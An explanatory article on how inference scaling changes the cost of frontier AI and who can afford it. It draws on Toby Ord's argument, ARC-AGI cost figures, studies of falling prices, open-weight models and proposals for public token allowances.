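# Inference scaling and unequal access to frontier AI

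## How spending more computation per question changes what AI costs

Inference scaling improves an AI model's output by using more computation each time someone runs it, instead of building a bigger model. It became commercially important in late 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning" model that writes out long stretches of working before it answers. The technique affects who can use the best AI because it changes who pays and when. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that, for a while, anyone could use the world's leading system for less than a dollar a day. If better answers come from extra computation on each question, the best answers go to people who can pay for more of it.

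Ord set out this argument in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He worries most that companies and governments could run very costly versions in private. Some critics reply that falling prices and freely downloadable models keep access wide. Others think the danger comes from models that the public cannot use at any price. All of them rely on claims about what AI costs to build and run, and how far spending on running it can replace spending on building it.

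### Paying once and paying every time

Companies build language models in stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word) across a very large body of writing. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions. Inference is running the finished model on a task, and inference compute is the computation this takes.

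Ord compares an AI model to an employee. Pre-training is like sending the employee through high school, university and perhaps graduate school, so that they start work knowing a great deal. Inference is like the time they spend on the job. If they have ten minutes to write a report for a client, they will put down whatever comes to mind. With 100 minutes, or 1,000, they can draft, criticise and rewrite the report, and the client sees only the final version.

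All users share the cost of training a model. If training costs $100 million, for example, that comes to $10 per user with ten million users and $1 per user with a hundred million. But using ten times as much inference compute on a question makes that question cost ten times as much, however many customers the company has. The distinction is not absolute, since bigger models also cost more per use, as Ord acknowledges.

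Companies can spend inference compute on training as well as on answering users. They run a model at great length to produce data or feedback for training a better one. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system from the AI company DeepMind. DeepMind had the model play games against itself while searching through possible moves and replies, which meant running the model thousands of times. It then trained the model to predict the results of the search directly, a step known as distillation. The new version was not quite as good as the old one with search, but it beat the old one without search, and DeepMind could repeat the process from there. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a revised version of the essay, mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on the output of many runs of o1. Inference compute used this way is again a one-off cost for the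 company, and later users get much of the benefit for the price of a short answer.

### A rough exchange rate

To compare the two kinds of spending, Ord's Forethought essay offers a rule of thumb, counted in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Under the rule, a tenfold increase in inference compute counts as about a fivefold increase in pre-training compute (0.7 orders of magnitude). If a company multiplies inference compute by 100, that counts as about 25 times more pre-training. The fivefold figure falls within the range from earlier research, which suggested that ten times more inference often improves results as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training.

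In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord gave an example of how this could affect prices. He treats each GPT generation as an increase of about 100 times in compute, and supposes that a model with transformative effects is two such increases beyond GPT-4. If pre-training provided both increases, the system might cost $1 an hour to run. If inference had to provide them, each hour would take 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as much compute and would cost $10,000.

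The example is looser than the rule because it treats a tenfold increase in inference as a substitute for a tenfold increase in pre-training. At 0.7, replacing four orders of magnitude of pre-training takes about 5.7 of inference, which would put the price near $500,000 an hour. But Ord expected any such price to fall over time, so that new groups of users would come in at $5,000, then $2,000, then $1,000. He also noted in the revised version that gains from inference at deployment often plateau after a few orders of magnitude, which neither calculation takes into account. Past that point, spending more brings no benefit until researchers find a way to make longer reasoning useful.

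### What o3 bought with 172 times the compute

The best-known measurement of inference scaling dates from December 2024, when ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI family of puzzle tests, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find this easy. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the original test's private puzzles, according to the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

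OpenAI asked for two settings, which differed in how many samples, or separate attempts, o3 made at each puzzle. These are the results on 100 puzzles that ARC Prize does not publish, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024):

| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens for all 100 puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
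| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

Dividing the tokens by the samples gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both columns, so the extra money paid for more attempts, not longer reasoning in each. The extra attempts cut the failure rate from 24.3% to 12.5%. At the high setting, o3 generated about 57 million tokens per puzzle, which Ord compared to the entire Encyclopaedia Britannica. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle for the same work.

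The dollar figures are uncertain because OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize had to use other models' prices. Its estimates for the high setting all assume the same amount of computation. The first was around $3,000 a puzzle. In spring 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive model, and the estimate rose to possibly $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. In December 2025 it adopted the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which gives the current estimate of $4,560.

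A score like that soon became cheap. By December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle, about 1/390 of the o3 preview's cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field as of February 2026, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 93.0% for $1.88, less than the human fee. In July 2026 *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an article on the commentary site The Algorithmic Bridge, put GPT-5.6 above 90% at a "negligible" cost per task. Vahdati and colleagues attribute the 390-fold fall largely to fewer parallel attempts, as newer models solve in a few tries puzzles that took o3 a thousand. They also warn that they cannot separate better reasoning from exposure to the test, whose public puzzles have been online since 2019.

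The o3 runs are good evidence that spending more could raise one model's score at one moment, but weak evidence that the price would stay high. They also don't suggest that enough spending can make up for a weak model. ARC Prize stressed that no amount of extra compute would have got these results from GPT-4, and OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles.

OpenAI never sold the system that scored 87.5%. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model, and the company indicated that this version did not offer the preview's level of compute. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it often failed to return an answer, and on puzzles solved at both medium and high, it consistently used more tokens at high.

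More reasoning does not always cost more. ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the test, consists of small games whose rules the player must discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that raising the model's effort from low to maximum lifted its score from 17.5% to 62.7%, while the cost of the whole test fell from about $38,000 to $26,000. Presumably a model that works out a game sooner wastes fewer moves on it. Changing the software around the model so that Astra could carry its reasoning over from one request to the next raised the score more, to above 96% at every effort setting, including none.

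### Bigger bills for bigger jobs

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised a different problem with treating rising bills as evidence of inference scaling. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), he points out that models now take on jobs that would take a person much longer than the jobs models did before, and that longer jobs naturally use more tokens. He proposes measuring the AI's cost as a fraction of what a human would charge for the same work.

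Suppose a model does a job for $5 that a person would do for $100, and its successor does a $1,000 job for $50. The bill has gone up tenfold, but the AI still costs 5% of the human price. If the successor instead needs $50 for the original $100 job, it costs 50% of the human price. Greenblatt counts only this second kind of increase as inference scaling, and it can't go on for long before hiring a person is cheaper. He expects that each model's costs will grow in proportion to the size of the task up to some point, as they do for people, and that extra spending beyond that point will achieve less and less. Better models can take on larger tasks before reaching that point.

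The o3 result is also inference scaling by this definition, since the puzzles stayed the same size while the cost rose from about 5 times the human fee to about 900 times. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the other kind, with exceptions such as the AI systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts illustrate the idea with made-up data, and he does not test it against actual costs. A reader suggested testing it by checking whether inference costs are doubling faster than the length of the tasks that models can complete.

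Greenblatt's fraction is probably the right measure for the economics of AI companies, but it doesn't measure whether a given user can afford the job. At 5% of the human price, a $50 job saves $950 for a firm that would otherwise have paid $1,000, but someone who has $5 still can't afford it.

### Whether pre-training had stalled

The $10,000 hour also depends on pre-training no longer bringing large gains, because otherwise nobody would need to get the same gains through inference. Ord had some evidence for this in February 2025. Unnamed employees at leading companies had told reporters that models much larger than GPT-4 were bringing only modest gains, possibly for lack of high-quality text. OpenAI then launched GPT-4.5, which had used ten times the compute of GPT-4, with very little publicity. Ord acknowledged that this was disputed, and the October revision raised the hypothetical ceiling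 to "GPT-5 level".

Better evidence came in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own figures. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) tracks the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 since then. Letting a model reason at length does not improve its score, so the scores are a fairly clean measure of pre-training alone.

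Analysts at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, fitted a trend to 13 of these models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen about seven times faster, by about 0.156 a year, since February 2026. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka took the same record as confirmation that pre-training is not levelling off.

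These numbers fit reasonably well with Ord's description of 2024 and 2025 as a slow period, but not with the idea of a ceiling. The record covers one company and one kind of text, and the trend alone is not enough to tell whether the speed-up came from more compute, better data or better methods. Inference during training could also have contributed, as Ord had suggested it might revive pre-training by supplying high-quality artificial text.

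Faster pre-training makes the $10,000 hour less likely because everyone who uses the model benefits, but it does not close the gap between users. Ord's rule adds the effects of pre-training and inference, so a customer who spends 100 times more on inference than another customer using the same model stays 1.4 effective orders of magnitude ahead, at least until the gains from inference plateau.

That gap is one of several kinds of unequal access. *Agentic Inequality*, a 2025 paper about AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, distinguishes three dimensions. Availability is whether someone can use such a system at all. For example, nobody outside OpenAI and its chosen testers could use the o3 preview. Quality is how capable the system is, and OpenAI's more expensive subscription tiers offer more of it. Quantity is how many copies someone can run. Inference compute can go towards quality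 or quantity, since the budget for 1,024 attempts at one puzzle would also cover one attempt at each of 1,024 puzzles.

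## Ord's argument that paying per question ends equal access

Ord's claim about access is mostly that people with more money will get better answers. In his Forethought essay, he argues that a growing part of what an AI system can do comes from computation the company runs separately for each question. The company pays for this computation every time, so it has to charge more for answers that need more of it, which customers with more money can better afford. Pre-training did not separate customers by budget, because all of them shared its cost.

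Ord compared the old arrangement to Coca-Cola as Andy Warhol described it. The President drinks it, Liz Taylor drinks it, and "no amount of money can get you a better coke". For a while ChatGPT was like that, at $20 a month. Then OpenAI added a $200-a-month plan for the version that used the most inference compute. In his May 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Ord said OpenAI could not afford to supply that much computation at the old price, and that more such plans would follow.

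The comparison makes the earlier period look more equal than it was. In *AI Is Not Egalitarian*, the blogger keroshan notes that nearly half the world earns less than $200 a month. Even the $20 plan would cost those people more than a tenth of their income.

The advantage of paying more also depends on the task. Ord expects extra inference to help most with problems that have checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and with work that takes people a long time. A customer might spend 1,000 times the normal amount on a hard maths problem and nothing extra on a simple question. Someone who wants a recipe therefore loses little on the cheap plan, while a small software firm competing with a large one could lose a lot.

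The step from costs to prices is less secure than the others. A company can sell computation at a loss as long as its investors will cover the losses. It can also keep the subscription price the same and reduce how much use it covers. Everyone then has the same model, but some people reach their limit sooner.

### Whether the expensive plans pay

Ord wasn't sure that companies would make much money from the higher plans. The test he gave Wiblin was how many customers accept a tenfold increase in price. If fewer than a tenth do, each plan earns less than the one below it. If a fifth do, each plan earns more. Suppose a company starts with a million customers at $20 a month, and either 5% or 20% of the customers at each level move up to the next:

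| Monthly price | If 5% move up each time | If 20% move up each time |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 950,000 customers pay $19 million | 800,000 customers pay $16 million |
| $200 | 47,500 customers pay $9.5 million | 160,000 customers pay $32 million |
| $2,000 | 2,500 customers pay $5 million | 40,000 customers pay $80 million |
| Total | $33.5 million | $128 million |

With only the $20 plan, the company would take in $20 million. The higher plans therefore add revenue even in the 5% case, and the company will probably keep selling them if the prices cover the computation. The company depends more on its richest customers in the 20% case, where 4% of customers provide more than 60% of the revenue. That gives it a strong reason to build products for them and money to buy more chips.

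Published figures show how many users pay for AI, but not how many of those subscribers would pay ten times more. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (July 2026) reports that OpenAI had more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or between 5% and 6%.

### More competitors and earlier warning

Ord also expected inference scaling to have some good effects, including more competition. He compared pre-training to writing a word processor, where nearly all of the cost comes before the first sale, so the best product can take the whole market and the third-best has trouble surviving. Selling inference is more like selling hammers, since each one costs money to make. Smaller companies have a better chance in a market like that, and competition between them should keep profit margins low, though it can't push prices below the cost of the computation for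 long. Wiblin suggested that the profits would go to chip makers instead, and Ord agreed that the one dominant supplier of the most powerful chips was in a better position to charge monopoly prices.

Society also gets some warning if the first AI systems to match human workers cost more than human wages. Those systems won't replace many people at first, and researchers can study them in the meantime. Ord's example was a system that costs $1 million an hour. It would be useless for ordinary work, but he thought a six-hour demonstration to the United Nations General Assembly could be worth the $6 million. Wiblin added that if prices fell tenfold each year, researchers who spent $10,000 an hour now could study systems that would cost $10 an hour in three years.

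High prices also limit how widely a company can use a new system. If each task takes 100 times more inference compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. This slows the disruption for the same reason it keeps poorer users out. The public gets the warning only if someone outside the company sees the system. Ord restricted all these predictions to "the next couple of years", and said that access after human-level AI arrives could be very equal or very unequal, depending on what people choose.

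### What Ord has changed since

Ord softened several claims in the October 2025 version. In February he had written that inference scaling would reduce the benefits and risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and break the strategy of regulating AI by training compute. In October he wrote that it would "somewhat" reduce those benefits and risks and "complicate" that strategy. The passage on access is also more cautious in places. Ord writes that inference scaling "may create" new forms of inequality, and he no longer mentions Coca-Cola. But he concludes as firmly as before that customers can no longer all expect much the same quality of AI.

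In a February 2026 question-and-answer thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord predicted that rising inference costs would limit how widely companies could offer their models and how many people could afford them. He therefore expected companies to return to pre-training to some extent, and suggested a split of perhaps 3:1:2 between pre-training, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and inference. A return to pre-training would weaken the argument about access somewhat.

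Ben West, a reader, asked about OpenAI's view that better models earn enough to justify their rising costs. He pointed out that if customers value a task by how long it would take a person, a task twice as long is worth only twice as much, which can't make up for a cost that more than doubles. But he thought this was probably too simple. Ord was unconvinced by OpenAI's evidence, which was that its compute and revenue had both tripled each year. He thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute the company could afford.

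The research group Epoch AI disagreed about how long the problem would last. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that each use can be expensive at first, but estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

Ord gave 80,000 Hours another interview in July 2026. The summary, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80000_Hours, 2026), is mainly about forecasting, and the inequality it describes is between AI companies. If AI begins to speed up AI research, the first company to benefit could gain a lead of many years. The summary does not retract his claim about customers.

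### What more money buys in late 2026

According to keroshan, by April 2026 the major AI companies' top plans cost about $200 a month, while cheaper plans typically cost $20 and had strict usage limits. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* now lists three paid plans for individuals: Pro, Max and Ultra. These plans and the company's plans for organisations give access to its best generally available model, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* does not include free users among those with access.

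So a Pro subscriber can use the same model as an Ultra subscriber, and in that sense the Coke is still the same, but the amount they can use differs. Anthropic launched an earlier version, Fable 5, in June. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted at the time that subscribers might soon need to buy usage credits. It also listed five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max. A customer who chooses a higher level generally uses up an allowance faster.

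Anthropic kept the same base price for the next version, Fable 5.1, but cut the charge by 75% for text that the model has already processed, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The developer paddo (2026) explains in *Two Meters* that this could lower the bill by up to 45% for customers who paid by the token. Subscribers don't, so they saved nothing, and some on the Max plan reported using up a five-hour allowance in 15 to 20 minutes.

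Anthropic's top models have become much cheaper for customers who pay by the token. Quartz (2026) reports that the restricted Mythos Preview had cost $125 per million output tokens since April and Fable 5 launched at $50 in June. Fable 5.2 costs $40, about a third of the April price. American businesses as a whole are also paying less per token, according to spending data reported by Fortune (2026).

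Fable 5.2 is still expensive compared with other models, though inference scaling is only part of the reason. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives figures that allow a rough breakdown. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs every model on the same set of tasks, so the difference does not come from giving Fable larger jobs:

| | Fable 5.2 at maximum effort | Median of comparable models | Ratio |
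|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens for the whole test | 275 million | 72.8 million | 3.8 |
| Price per million output tokens | $40 | $10 | 4 |
| Cost of output | $11,000 | $728 | 15 |

The higher token count and the higher price per token contribute about equally to the fifteenfold difference. The higher token count is the effect Ord described. The higher price per token could come from a larger model, a bigger profit margin or a shortage of chips, and we can't tell which from the price alone. The calculation leaves out the cost of input, so it is only a rough estimate of the total.

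Customers can also pay for speed. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that a "fast mode" produces text up to 2.5 times faster at double the price per token. This saves time but doesn't make the model do more reasoning.

Using the better model can make a large difference. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next model down, in its November 2026 launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. These figures compare two models and don't measure how much either one gains from extra reasoning.

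The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. Opus scores about 21%, far above anything available a year earlier but well below Fable. The improvement matters more to someone who wants a job done, while the gap with Fable matters more to a freelancer bidding against people who use it.

### Proposals to give everyone a minimum

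Several writers have since made similar arguments. In April, Asia Times (2026) used the phrase "token inequality" and argued that email and broadband began as privileges and spread to almost everyone, while AI companies began with generous free services and are now cutting them back. In *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that falling prices alone will not close the divide.

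Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, makes a more detailed proposal in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (2026). He wants Congress to guarantee every American a monthly allowance of tokens. His example is Maria, who owns a taqueria in Texas. Her landlord's lawyer, her insurer and her largest competitor all use AI against her interests, while she has only a free chatbot that stops after five exchanges.

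Under Frazier's plan, the Treasury would buy tokens in bulk from certified companies, and Maria could spend hers on any certified model. The money would come from a charge on the revenue of the largest AI developers, or from the existing fund that subsidises broadband. Frazier prefers his plan to the "Universal Basic Compute" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed, because it would not leave one company in control. He also rejects an auction system that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested, because an auction guarantees nobody anything.

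Frazier doesn't say how large the allowance should be. At $20 a month for each of about 340 million Americans, it would cost roughly $80 billion a year. Ignoring input costs, $20 would buy 500,000 output tokens from Fable 5.2. That is plenty for answering an eviction notice, but less than 1% of what OpenAI's o3 preview used on a single puzzle at its high setting. The allowance would help people who now have almost nothing, but it would not do much about the gap Ord described, since wealthy users could still buy far more.

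Public oversight can run into the same problem. According to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI*, Frazier told a panel that METR and Redwood Research had used $400,000 in credits from OpenAI to produce a 91-page report on the company. Another panellist called for a tax on tokens.

### Skill and interest

Users differ in skill as well as in what they can afford. Nearly half of American adults use AI chatbots, but Axios reports that they mostly use them to look up basic information, and that even where AI is free, "most people don't know what to do with it". Aghnia (2026), in *AI and the new inequality question*, argues that inequality at work increasingly depends on who can turn AI tools into reliable results. Some of Frazier's own evidence fits this explanation better than it fits his. He mentions people who represent themselves in court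 and don't know whether or how they can use AI, and giving them free tokens would not solve that problem.

The objection is a good reason to doubt that cheaper tokens would equalise the benefits of AI, but it is weaker as a reply to Ord, whose argument is about people who know what they want from a model and can't pay for it. Skill also depends partly on money. According to Axios, the most advanced users have spent hundreds of hours on trial and error with systems that change every few weeks, and a subscriber who reaches the usage limit in 20 minutes gets much less practice.

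## The argument that falling prices and open models keep access wide

High prices for AI have not lasted long so far. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, while Moore's law for computer chips brought a doubling every 18 months. Someone who can't afford the best system today should therefore be able to afford its equal before long. Altman wrote that by 2035 anyone should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone had in 2025.

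Altman's example was a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) records prices of $37.50 per million tokens for GPT-4 and $7.50 for GPT-4o, a fivefold fall. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from July 2024, cost $0.26, about 1/144 of GPT-4's price, so Altman probably meant that model. It still beat the original GPT-4 in Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers.

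Altman thought that driving down the cost of intelligence might be enough to make people more equal, but he did not assume it would be, and he was open to giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget". He has continued to make the case for cheaper AI. In Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI prepares to keep cutting prices*, a Chinese summary of his remarks, he presents an 80% price cut as a way to put powerful, cheap AI in everyone's hands. In August 2026, TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reported that he was worried about a few powerful companies controlling AI.

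OpenAI also sells the $200 plan that Ord took as a sign of unequal access, and it spends far more than that on some of its own questions. Altman discussed this spending in an October 2026 interview on the Cheeky Pint podcast, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*. A Chinese account of the interview, Huxiu's *OpenAI founder Altman on the Codex outage* (2026), reports that OpenAI used about $10 million of computation on one proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

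Altman also said he disliked charging by the token. OpenAI had planned to charge one price per task for its next generation of models, so OpenAI, rather than the customer, would have paid for long reasoning. But customers objected that they couldn't see what such a price covered, and preferred to pay by the token even if it cost more.

### How fast prices have fallen

Estimates of how fast prices have fallen vary widely, mostly because researchers measure different things. In a 2025 study, Epoch AI took scores that earlier models had reached on six benchmarks, or standard tests, and tracked the cheapest model that could match each score. The price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50, and the fastest falls began after January 2024.

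Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its earlier price figures because they use many more tokens, which makes comparisons of token prices misleading. Ord's argument is largely about those models. In its February 2026 reply to him, Epoch cautioned that the figures were not ideal evidence because of this omission, and that they were probably unusually vulnerable to companies training models towards the tests.

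Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, avoid the problem by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on the whole test. A model that reasons for longer then counts as more expensive. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025, and their main estimates cover models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones:

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a given score | 90% confidence interval |
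|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

A figure below 1 would mean that costs rose, so the software result, which is based on only 13 data points, is consistent with no fall in costs. This is a significant gap in the evidence because programming is one of the tasks where Ord expects extra inference to help most.

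The newest estimate is that the price of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold each year. It comes from an Epoch study of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, which Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall.

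The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by a factor of about 75 a year. Two years later, it falls by a factor of 4.7 a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Better chips explain only a small part of the fall. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026) estimates that chip performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, which leaves a factor of almost 9 to be explained by smaller models, better software and lower profit margins. One reader of the study pointed out that some of the fall could also come from companies selling at a loss.

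Customers get these savings only if they keep switching models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected posted prices for 3,208 models and found that the price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year. The paper's August version estimated that the quality-adjusted price per token roughly halved each year, and a November revision put the fall nearer 40%. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had not kept falling, because reasoning models' token use had grown faster than token prices fell. These findings are much less encouraging than Epoch's, probably in part because Epoch follows only the cheapest model at each score. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates also shrink by almost half when they include every model.

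All these figures are for a fixed level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model was best at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. They explain how both trends can hold with an example in which inference becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times more of it, so the best result costs 10 times more than before. They warn that access to the best models could become concentrated among users with large budgets, a concern Ord shares.

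*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports a similar split in token prices. The price of cheap models halved about every 1.1 years, while the price of flagship models followed almost no trend. But Du defines a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens. A model drops out of the group when its price falls below that threshold, so the definition partly explains the lack of a trend.

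### Ord and Epoch on longer answers

In February 2026, Epoch replied to Ord's argument that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by enabling them to make good use of longer outputs, which add to the cost of every use.

He also argued that reinforcement learning was an inefficient use of compute, based on two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times more compute for inference raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. Matching the gain from inference would therefore require increasing training compute 100 times twice, or 10,000 times in total.

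Epoch agreed that harder tasks often need longer outputs. It was less convinced by the 10,000 figure, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes and there were few data points. Researchers elsewhere had also found a training method that improved scores more than twice as fast as a standard one, though at a much smaller scale.

The main objection was that the expense would not last. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million. Token use fell about ninefold, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell threefold. That is a fall of about fivefold a year, at the low end of Epoch's overall estimate of 5 to 10 times.

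Epoch's example was an AI system that could replicate the web interface for a complex economic model at a cost of $50,000. If costs fell tenfold a year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If they fell fivefold a year, it would still cost $2,000 after two years.

Ord replies that prices can't keep falling at this rate and will eventually reach a floor. Epoch accepts some of the reasons for expecting a floor. Companies cut costs partly by distilling large models into small ones, and models below some size probably can't handle general tasks well. Distilled models also seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

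The slowdown from 75 to 4.7 times a year could indicate such a floor, but it could equally come from companies losing their early premium. A floor would limit access only if it were above what people can pay. Nobody would be shut out if the price of a science question stayed at $0.0004, but many people would be if the price of the economic model stopped falling at $500.

### How long poorer users have to wait

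If prices keep falling at a steady rate, we can convert a difference in budgets into a delay:

years of delay = log(price gap) / log(yearly fall in price)

For example, if one user can spend 100 times as much as another on a task, and prices fall tenfold a year, the poorer user has to wait two years for the same result. This table uses Gundlach and colleagues' range and Epoch's newest estimate:

| Price gap | Fall of 5 times a year | Fall of 10 times a year | Fall of 13 times a year |
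|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 1.0 years | 0.9 years |
| 100 times | 2.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 10,000 times | 5.7 years | 4.0 years | 3.6 years |

A $10 million proof costs 50,000 times as much as a month on OpenAI's $200 plan, so a subscriber would wait between four and seven years for prices to fall enough to afford a similar proof. Small gaps may close sooner than the table suggests, because prices fall fastest at first. If prices fell at the initial rate of 75-fold a year, a tenfold gap would close in about six months.

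However, AI models can improve a lot in a year. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the software tasks they can complete was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a length as within reach if the model succeeds half the time. The best public models reached up to 27 hours. On that trend, someone using models a year behind could delegate only tasks of less than three hours.

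How much it matters to have the newest model depends on the use. A person who wants help with a tax return loses little by using last year's model once it is good enough. A company trying to find flaws in its software before attackers do could lose a lot, because the attackers may have this year's model.

Altman's essay also implies that the gap would persist. He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, a user who spends ten times as much as others gets one extra step of intelligence. A tenfold fall in prices each year gives everyone one more step, so the user who spends more stays one step ahead.

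Altman added that the value of each further step grows faster than exponentially. If so, the same lead becomes worth more every year, even though the poorer user also keeps gaining. He was writing about value to society, and one user's advantage may not grow the same way. But his three observations give no reason to think that falling prices alone would close the gap.

### DeepSeek-R1 and models that anyone can run

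Open-weight models can shorten the wait because the original developer no longer sets the price or decides who gets access. The best early example was R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI first previewed o1. DeepSeek published the model's weights under a licence that let anyone use, modify and sell it.

In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 79.2% and 75.7% for o1. R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens, while o1 cost $15. DeepSeek also released six smaller open models distilled from R1. The smallest had 1.5 billion parameters to R1's 671 billion and could run on an ordinary laptop.

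Du argues that R1's low price shows o1's high price came from market power, since nobody could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. This is probably too strong. DeepSeek may have had much lower costs, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. But R1 showed that a company could not count on charging o1's prices for long.

Ord replies that people who download a model must still supply the computation to run it. Open weights lower the price of each token but don't change how many tokens a hard problem needs. The o3 preview's high setting used about 57 million tokens per puzzle. At R1's launch price of $2.19 per million output tokens, those tokens would cost about $125. This is far below the $4,560 estimate for o3, but it is still a lot for one puzzle, and R1 might not have solved it.

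Open models have stayed fairly close to the best closed ones since then. In December 2026 Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch estimated in October that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

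If task length doubles every 3.6 months, a model three months behind the leading one can complete tasks a little over half as long, and a model six to seven months behind can complete tasks between a quarter and a third as long. These comparisons leave out models that companies have not released.

Open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are further behind. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts their lag at a year or less. Gundlach and colleagues found that open models offered the best value at low and medium cost as of November 2025, while closed models mostly had the best scores.

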